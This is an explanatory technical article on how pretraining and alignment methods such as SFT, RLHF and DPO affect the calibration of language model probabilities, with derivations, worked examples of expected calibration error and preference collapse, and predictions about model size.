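# How Alignment Changes the Calibration of Language Model Probabilities, and Whether Model Size Matters

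## What a next-token probability means before alignment

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In alignment, which many papers call post-training, they adjust the base model to follow instructions and produce responses that people prefer. The chatbots in everyday use are aligned models.

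Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and the same test applies to a language model that answers exam questions. Base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. After alignment, the same models are usually overconfident, assigning probabilities of 90% or more to answers that are right much less often. The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less prone to this overconfidence, though many researchers believe they are.

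Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable in practice if only one has low confidence in its wrong answers. They also reviewed the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with models whose weights anyone can download.

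### Tokens, logits and temperature

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, may enter a model as four tokens: D, EEP, SEE and K. At each position the network computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

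$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Suppose there are only four tokens, with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. A temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.85, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.02.

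The four tokens stay in the same order in all three cases because dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot reorder them. Changing the temperature therefore changes a model's confidence but not its accuracy, so temperature can also be used to correct overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only adjustment linear in the logits that changes confidence without changing accuracy. They also prove that the entropy of a single prediction, a standard measure of its uncertainty, rises with temperature. The probabilities approach equality at very high temperatures, and the top token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature nears zero.

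The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. A long response therefore has a tiny probability even when every token is likely, and most work on token-level calibration uses only single-token answers.

### Why training on text favours calibration

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1.

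Consider one context, and let $q_k$ be the share of cases in which token $k$ follows it. If the model's probabilities are $p_k$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k + \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $p_k = q_k$ for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies. If a context continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, a model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611. Raising that probability to 0.9 increases the average loss to 0.765, because the loss is much higher when "coffee" appears. Lowering it to 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.693.

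In expectation, only the true conditional distribution minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard result that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) states for classifiers in general. A base model's probability of 0.7 for "tea" is therefore an estimate that, in text like the training text, "tea" comes next in 70% of similar contexts.

However, the result is about an optimal predictor, and no real network is optimal. Guo and colleagues also showed that minimising cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration. Their 110-layer image classifier, trained with this loss, had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Once such a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident, which makes it overconfident on new images.

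An imperfect model can still be calibrated, and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for this in yes-or-no prediction. A loss is strictly proper if predicting the true probability gives a lower expected loss than any other prediction, as is the case with cross-entropy. Under such a loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its expected loss. For example, if the outcome happens in only 60% of the cases where the predictor gives 0.7, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 would lower the loss. A calibrated predictor can still be poor in other respects.

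The condition can fail. Błasiok and colleagues construct a simple data set on which logistic regression, which also minimises cross-entropy, is badly miscalibrated because its formula is too rigid to make the correction. A large neural network can represent such corrections with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues also suggest why language models avoid the miscalibration of older image classifiers. Those classifiers trained repeatedly on small data sets until they had memorised them, so a low training loss was little evidence of a low loss on new images. Language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that their training loss is nearly the same as their loss on new text.

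Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the argument for base models in a particularly compact form. Take all the strings to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and call this set $A$. Let $\hat{p}(A)$ be the total probability that the model puts on the set, and $p(A)$ the share of the training distribution that falls in it. Now multiply the model's probability for every string in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Up to a constant, the loss as a function of $s$ is

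$$L(s) = -p(A)\log s + \log\big(s\,\hat{p}(A) + 1 - \hat{p}(A)\big)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$, where nothing has changed yet, is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$. The slope is the calibration gap. If the model puts 0.7 on a set that makes up 0.6 of the text, the slope is 0.1, and shrinking $s$ to about 0.64 would close the gap and lower the loss. A model that could gain from so crude an adjustment has not finished training. For any network able to approximate the rescaling, ordinary optimisation should leave the gap small.

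The conclusion is modest, as Kalai and colleagues note. It covers a single threshold, whereas the usual measures of calibration cover all levels of confidence. A model that gave every string the same probability would also have a gap of zero.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the reasoning to all levels of confidence and to answers of any length. They prove that a model is calibrated over a set of answer classes exactly when no reweighting based on its own confidence in the top class would reduce its loss. Applying this result to real models requires assuming that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy for the network to learn. They call this assumption plausible but have only partial proofs of it. It is most credible where the model's distribution over answers is easy to work out from the question before the response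 begins.

### Frequency in text and the chance of being right

Calibration here is measured against the training text, so a probability can match how often people write something without matching how often it is true. If 60% of the passages that raise a question go on to repeat a popular misconception, a perfect text predictor gives the misconception a probability of 60%, which is its correct frequency in the text but not the chance that it is true. Kalai and colleagues list such errors, inherited from the training text, among the causes of false output from base models.

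Error-free training text would not eliminate the falsehoods either. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that even under ideal conditions, a model that predicts text well should hallucinate, meaning produce plausible falsehoods. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues estimates how often this happens for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a classical estimate of how much the sample has missed altogether. For a missing birthday, a model can do no better than spread its probability over the calendar. The date it produces will almost certainly be false, even though the tiny probability it assigned to each date is accurate. Calibration therefore does not make a model's output true,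 even where its probabilities equal the chance of being right.

A next-token probability also depends on wording. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". A probability of 0.4 on "Paris" as the first token may therefore reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather than the city.

Multiple-choice questions remove most of these difficulties, which is why so much of the research relies on them. The questions usually come from MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) follows the common procedure of placing five solved examples, each with its correct letter, before the question and reading off the model's next-token probabilities. The prompt then looks like an exam book with an answer key,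 where the letter after a question is nearly always correct. In such text, C comes next about as often as C is correct, so a model that estimates the text frequency well also estimates the chance of being right. The answer is a single token, so the model has no uncertainty about how to phrase it.

The same paper also tests the model on ordinary text, where its prediction for a token at a random position is correct by definition if it matches the actual token. On MMLU, a prediction that fits the text is a correct answer only to the extent that the prompt leads the model to predict text with reliable answers. The argument from training also has to hold for exam questions in particular, since a model could be well calibrated over its whole training text but poorly calibrated on the small part that resembles MMLU.

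Some probability always goes to tokens other than the four letters. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, follow the usual practice of dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four. In this line of work, confidence means the resulting probability of the top answer. If A has probability 0.45 and the other three letters have 0.30 together, the model's confidence in A is 0.45/0.75, or 0.60. This differs from the percentage a model writes when asked how sure it is, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated on either one and poorly on the other.

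### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. With ten bins, for example, one holds answers with confidence above 0.8 and up to 0.9. For each bin, they compute the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may reflect only a few answers.

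Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. Take ten answers, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and let three in each group be right.

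| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Half the answers have a gap of 0.3 and half have none, so the ECE is 0.15.

There is a quicker way to the same figure. The model's mean confidence is 0.75, its accuracy is 0.60, and the difference is 0.15. This works whenever no group is underconfident. Every gap is then confidence minus accuracy, the absolute-value signs do nothing, and the weighted sum collapses:

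$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

The ECE is never smaller than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because the gaps of overconfident and underconfident groups can cancel in that difference but not in the ECE. Suppose a model gives ten answers with confidence 0.9, of which six are right, and ten with confidence 0.6, of which nine are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, yet the ECE is 0.30. The inequality also follows from a lemma in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), which expresses the ECE as the largest weighted average of the errors over all weightings between −1 and 1. One such weighting gives every answer the same weight, which yields the plain difference.

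Confidence cannot exceed 1, so by this identity the ECE of a model that is overconfident throughout is at most 1 minus its accuracy. That limit is 0.50 at 50% accuracy and 0.10 at 90%. Larger models are usually more accurate, so their ECE can be lower than that of smaller models for that reason alone, even if they put nearly all their probability on one answer every time.

### Where ECE misleads

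ECE depends on the choice of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) calls binned estimates highly sensitive to implementation choices and inherently biased. Gopalan and Hu give an extreme example with yes-or-no outcomes. Half the cases always turn out "no", and the predictor gives them a probability of "yes" just under one half. The other half always turn out "yes", and it gives them a probability just over one half. With an odd number of equal-width bins, all the cases fall in the middle bin, where the average prediction and the share of "yes" are both one half, so the ECE is zero. With an even number, a bin boundary at one half separates the two groups, and the ECE is close to one half.

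Real data are rarely that extreme, but the choice of bins still biases the ECE. Wide bins let opposite errors cancel, which lowers it. Narrow bins on a small test hold few answers each, so chance differences between accuracy and confidence raise it. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the measured ECE of a model with fixed calibration falls as the test set grows. Most researchers use 10, 15 or 20 bins. Small differences in ECE between papers that used different bins or different numbers of questions therefore mean little.

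A model can also have a low ECE when it does no better than guessing. Xiao and colleagues point out that, on four-option questions where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always gives 25% to every option has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 25%. This is a concern with small base models, many of which barely beat guessing on MMLU and will look well calibrated if their probabilities stay near 25%.

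The Brier score is a partial remedy because it reflects both how well calibrated the confidence is and how informative it is. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its drawback is that a change in the score may come from either calibration or informativeness.

### Calibration and discrimination

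Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

In the worked example above, right and wrong answers are spread in the same way over the two levels of confidence, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and answers given 0.9 are right no more often than answers given 0.6. A model can also discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model is right half the time, with confidence 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, since a threshold of 0.985 would catch every error, but its ECE is about 0.49. Setting aside the least reliable answers requires discrimination, while reading 0.8 as "right four times in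 five" requires calibration.

Changing the temperature can improve or ruin calibration, but it usually has little effect on discrimination. That effect is not always zero, because temperature can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. For example, one question might have answer probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and another 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. The first has the higher confidence at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.5 the confidences become 0.52 and 0.69, which reverses their order even though the top answer to each question stays the same.

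### The stages of alignment

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which some papers call instruction tuning, usually comes first. Developers continue next-token training on example instructions paired with good responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the model's probabilities still estimate frequencies, but in a much smaller and more uniform body of text. Several passes over a small dataset can also cause the same problem as in the old image classifiers, where the training loss keeps falling but the loss on new data does not.

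Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgments of which of several responses is best. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments. The language model then generates responses, and developers train it to give higher probability to those the reward model scores highly, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty limits how far the model moves from a frozen earlier copy of itself, the reference model.

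Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a reward model. It raises the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the same ratio in the reference model.

RLHF and DPO do not train a model to match the frequency of anything. The proof by Nakkiran and colleagues requires a proper loss such as cross-entropy, so they predict calibration only after pretraining and SFT. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, although it does not rule it out.

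## How alignment training moves the probabilities

A base model might give the options of a four-option question probabilities of 0.55 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D. If the model is calibrated, then over many such questions A is right 55% of the time, B 25%, C 15% and D 5%. If alignment raises A's probability to 0.90 but A is still right 55% of the time, the model has become overconfident in A by 0.35. Each kind of alignment training can cause this, as a few lines of algebra show.

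### Supervised fine-tuning and repeated passes

SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss, so it is not obvious why it would harm calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 on each of a set of fresh multiple-choice questions. A is then the response in about 55% of the examples, and each of these raises A's logit in proportion to 1 − 0.55, or 0.45. Each of the other 45% lowers it in proportion to 0.55. The increases and decreases cancel, so on average the loss leaves a calibrated model unchanged.

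The balance holds only while the model treats these questions alike. An SFT dataset often has a single response per prompt, and developers may train on it several times. A large network can tell the prompts apart by their wording and, after a few passes, can learn the response to each one separately. With only one recorded response for a prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 1. If the response is A and training adjusts only the four logits, with a step size of 1, the first pass raises A's probability from 0.55 to 0.70 and the second raises it to 0.78. Each further pass raises it again by a smaller amount.

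This does no harm on the training prompts, where the loss depends only on the recorded response. The harm comes on new questions because, like Guo and colleagues' image classifiers, a network can lower its training loss partly by making its logits larger in general. Accuracy need not suffer. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on multiple-choice questions, using a next-token loss over both question and answer with no calibration term. Accuracy reached 90%, but calibration was poor. SFT does not always have this effect, and the same team used a milder version to repair the calibration of aligned models.

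### The optimum of reward with a penalty

RLHF replaces the frequency target with a reward. Let $\rho_k$ be the reference model's probability for answer $k$, $\pi_k$ the new probability and $r_k$ the reward. The training objective is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_k \pi_k r_k - \beta \sum_k \pi_k \log\frac{\pi_k}{\rho_k}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much a departure costs. To find the best $\pi$, write $r_k$ as $\beta \log e^{r_k/\beta}$ and combine the two sums:

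$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_k \pi_k \log\frac{\pi_k}{\rho_k e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

The terms $\rho_k e^{r_k/\beta}$ do not add up to 1, so divide them by their total, $Z$, to make a probability distribution $\pi^*$. Then

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*_k = \frac{\rho_k\, e^{r_k/\beta}}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof with the same steps. At the optimum, the only change to each answer's logit is the addition of $r_k/\beta$.

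Suppose the reference model is the calibrated base model, $\beta = 0.5$, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for the other answers. Since $e^{1/0.5}$ is about 7.39, A's term becomes 0.55 × 7.39, or 4.06, while the other three terms still total 0.45. A's new probability is 4.06/4.51, or about 0.90. The table gives the optimum for this reward and several others.

| Reward for A, B, C, D | $\beta$ | A | B | C | D |
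|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all four | any | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

In the last two rows, the reward for each answer equals its chance of being right, which is the average reward a perfect grader would give. Suppose the grader gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to the wrong ones, on a large set of questions that the model cannot tell apart. A is right on 55% of them, so its average reward is 0.55. The base model was calibrated and the grader makes no mistakes, yet training raises the probability of A from 0.55 to about 0.71, or to 0.97 with the weaker penalty. A model can therefore become overconfident without a biased reward or careless human judges.

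Reading the formula as Bayes' rule, as the title of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* suggests, helps explain why. The reference probability acts as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. But a calibrated model's 0.55 already reflects all the model's information about the answer, so a reward based only on how likely A is to be right counts the same evidence twice. If the reference model is calibrated, the four probabilities stay the same only when all four answers get equal reward.

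A reward that favours a less likely answer can harm calibration more, since it can change which answer is most likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the penalty strength $\beta$ at which two responses become equally likely. For A and B here, with a reward of 1 on B and 0 on A, it is $\beta = 1/\log(0.55/0.25)$, or about 1.27. Any weaker penalty makes B more likely than A. In the table's third row, the model has a confidence of 0.71 in B, which is right a quarter of the time.

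Because the reward enters as $r/\beta$, small differences in reward have a large effect when $\beta$ is small. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, makes the better-rewarded response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the loss from training on an imperfect reward also grows exponentially with the size of the reward's errors and with $1/\beta$.

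Without a KL penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, because any probability on a lower-reward answer reduces the average. The 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues gives the example of two responses that people prefer in the proportion 51 to 49. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, and a model that maximises this reward alone never produces the second. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the reward objective itself. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts the objective's push towards a single answer, and developers have to tune it carefully to avoid collapse.

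### How far training gets towards the optimum

These figures assume perfect optimisation, which real training may not reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence for a safety task and a summarisation task. Models trained with PPO, DPO or GRPO (a relative of PPO) all fell well short of it.

Stopping training early has much the same effect as a stronger penalty. An idealised training step multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r_k}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the total to 1. After $t$ steps without a penalty, the probabilities are proportional to $\rho_k e^{\eta t r_k}$, which is the penalised optimum with $\beta = 1/(\eta t)$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a reward of 1 for A, 200 steps would take A to 0.90, and 1,000 steps would take it above 0.999. The odds between two answers grow exponentially with training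 time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise finds that, under idealised learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes changes linearly.

The formula can also be used to adjust the strength of alignment after training. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier result that blending the logits of the aligned and reference models approximates a change in $\beta$. In the example where A's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.90, an equal blend gives 0.77, which is exactly the optimum for $\beta = 1$. For responses of many tokens, the match is only approximate.

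### Preference collapse

So far the rewards have been invented numbers. In RLHF they come from human choices, through a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of people who prefer response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between the rewards:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_1 - r_2 = \log\frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{1 - P(1 \succ 2)}$$

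If 70% of people prefer response 1, the difference is $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85. By the formula for the optimum, the odds between the two responses after training are

$$\frac{\pi^*_1}{\pi^*_2} = \frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2}\, e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta} = \frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2}\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives both responses equal probability, so that $\rho_1/\rho_2 = 1$. At $\beta = 1$ the odds are 7 to 3, the same as among people. At $\beta = 0.1$ they are $(7/3)^{10}$, roughly 4,800 to 1, and response 1 has 99.98% of the two responses' combined probability. The model then almost never produces the response that 30% of people preferred, even though the reward model in this example is perfect.

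Xiao and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse. A split of 70 to 30 is realistic, given the disagreement rates of 23% and 37% they cite from two earlier studies with trained labellers. They also point to a bias that remains at $\beta = 1$. With a 70 to 30 split, if the reference model favours response 1 by 9 to 1, the odds after training are 9 × 7/3, or 21 to 1. If it favours response 2 by 9 to 1, response 1 ends with only about 21%, although most people prefer it. In their tests on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's preference between two of its own responses was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect the reference model's preferences are so extreme because the responses differ in length, and longer responses are usually much less probable.

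Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The optimum is then proportional to $e^{r}$, with no reference probability and no division by $\beta$, so a 70/30 preference stays 70/30. This simple version sometimes produced unnatural text, so they recommend applying the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. On Llama-2-7B, this restricted version reduced their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, still far from zero.

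The same experiments suggest that collapse is milder in practice than the formula implies. With standard RLHF on Llama-2-7B, output entropy fell from 1.05 at $\beta = 1$ to 0.92 at $\beta = 0.1$. A drop is expected, but this one is small for a tenfold cut in the penalty.

Preference collapse concerns the share of people who like a response, whereas calibration on a multiple-choice exam concerns the chance that an answer is correct. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues proposed a link between the two. They argue that a model trained to put nearly all its probability on one response of a pair does the same with unseen pairs, and then with the options of a multiple-choice question, whether or not the favoured option is correct. This hypothesis is plausible, but it does not follow from the algebra, because preference data consist mostly of whole responses to requests, and a reward for helpful prose does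 not determine the reward for answering "C".

Their evidence is that four aligned models, one trained with RLHF and three with DPO, had an ECE between 0.14 and 0.20 on a mixture of exam questions. But they chose these models because the models were poorly calibrated. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests, partly because it was unclear which stage of training it represented. The four results therefore do not show how common such overconfidence is.

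### DPO and the growing margin

DPO aims at the same optimum without a reward model. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out, one can solve the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

In the difference between two rewards the unknown $Z$ cancels. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that needs only the two models' probabilities for the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$:

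$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\rho(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\rho(y_l)}$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, which turns any number into a probability, and $\Delta$ is the margin. The margin is zero at the start of training, when the model and the reference model are identical. A margin of 5 means training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 148.

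*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes this as a simple cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy was the source of calibration in pretraining, where it scored the token probabilities, but DPO applies it to $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, the model's implied probability that a person will prefer $y_w$. Suppose the data contain the same pair many times and 70% of the labels favour $y_w$. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7$, which is a calibrated forecast of human choice. At $\beta = 0.1$ this requires a margin of 8.5, which means the odds between the responses have grown by a factor of about 4,800. The token probabilities are therefore distorted to produce a calibrated prediction about people.

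Real preference datasets usually contain each pair once, with one label, so the observed preference is 100% and the best forecast is 1. Since $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ reaches 1 only at an infinite margin, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Alignment Paradox* from the slope of the loss, $-\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is negative at every finite margin. These values for $\beta = 0.1$ show how the push towards a wider margin weakens as the margin grows.

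| Margin $\Delta$ | Loss | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

Huang and colleagues then argue that when a model has not learned a fact, training lowers the loss by enlarging the model's final logits, which raises its confidence without teaching it the fact. This claim about how networks behave needs experimental support, because the slope only concerns the relative probability of two responses.

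RLHF has a safeguard that DPO lacks, a separately trained reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports that this reward model is an important restraint, and that without one a model may converge to giving a single response every time. A reward model gives finite scores even to pairs on which all the labels agree, particularly if developers stop training it early.

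In practice, the DPO margin stays finite partly because developers often train for one epoch (one pass over the data), or a few at most. More passes widen the gap between the model's top two tokens, which Huang and colleagues measured at 3.61 logits after one epoch and 4.51 after ten. Stopping early also limits the damage, but Xiao and colleagues stress in their 2024 paper that it cannot remove the bias in RLHF, because the target itself is biased. The same is true of DPO, which shares that target.

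Disagreement among labels also limits the margin. If similar pairs carry opposite labels and the model cannot distinguish them, widening the margin on one raises the loss on the other. Developers can build a limit into the loss by assuming that a fraction $\epsilon$ of all labels are wrong. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes such a loss, in which a term of weight $1 - \epsilon$ pushes the margin up and a term of weight $\epsilon$ pushes it down. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two terms balance at $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.9$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is a margin of about 22, which is finite but still large.

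Identity preference optimisation (IPO) was designed to avoid this problem. Its reward is the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) gives IPO's stopping point as a margin of $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. At the optimum, even a unanimous preference therefore multiplies the odds of the preferred response by no more than 148. With only two responses, sampled equally often, a 70/30 preference multiplies the odds by about 7, compared with 4,800 under DPO. IPO still has no term for whether an answer is correct.

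These margins are for whole responses, so they don't directly show how much the probability of an answer letter changes. In a pair of responses 200 tokens long, a margin of 10 could come from a change of 0.05 per token in the log-probabilities, whereas for a single-token answer the same margin would mean near-certainty. How much training changes the probabilities of the letters on an exam depends on how the network generalises, and only experiments can measure that.

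The margin also doesn't determine which responses gain probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that both responses can become less likely while the margin between them widens, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Suppose DPO trains a model to prefer A to B on the example question. Moving A from 0.55 to 0.30 and B from 0.25 to 0.01 would lower the loss, since the odds of A over B would rise from about 2 to 30, but most of the probability would now be on C and D.

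Razin and colleagues found shifts of this kind even when they trained on one prompt with single-token responses. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to a minimum of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Preference training can therefore make a model confident in an answer that was never marked as preferred in the training data. Such shifts are most likely when the preferred and rejected responses are similar, so the effect should vary considerably between datasets.

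### What this predicts for larger models

We can infer how parameter scale matters from the formula for the optimum if we assume that models of different sizes receive the same reward with the same penalty. Suppose again that $\beta = 0.5$, and that the reward is 1 for the answer the model already ranks first and 0 for the others. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the top answer by 7.39 in every case, but how much confidence changes depends on how confident the base model was.

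| Calibrated base confidence | After alignment | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.04 |

Larger base models are usually more accurate, and if they are also calibrated, they must assign high confidence more often. Suppose a small model has a confidence of 0.55 on 80% of its questions and 0.95 on the other 20%, while a large model has 0.55 on 20% and 0.95 on 80%. If both are calibrated before alignment, their ECE is zero and their accuracies are 63% and 87%. After the same alignment, ECE rises to 0.29 for the small model and 0.10 for the large one.

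On any question where the small and large models started with the same confidence, they end with the same overconfidence. The large model has a lower ECE after alignment because it was unsure on fewer questions, not because it is more resistant to alignment. The highest ECE a model can reach is 1 minus its accuracy, which is 0.37 for the small model and 0.13 for the large one, and each model's ECE is about 80% of that ceiling. If this account is right, the advantage of large models should shrink on harder questions, where they too are often unsure.

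The prediction for the very smallest models depends on the reward. If the reward is higher for whichever answer the model ranks first, a model that is barely better than guessing becomes the most overconfident, as the table shows. If the reward comes from a perfect grader, four answers that each have a 25% chance of being right earn the same average reward, so their probabilities do not move. The worst overconfidence would then appear in models whose accuracy is above chance but still low.

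The assumption of equal treatment may also fail for real models. Developers may train their larger models for longer or on different data. A larger network can also memorise a small SFT dataset in fewer passes, which would have the opposite effect. A measured trend with size could therefore reflect how the models were trained as much as their number of parameters.

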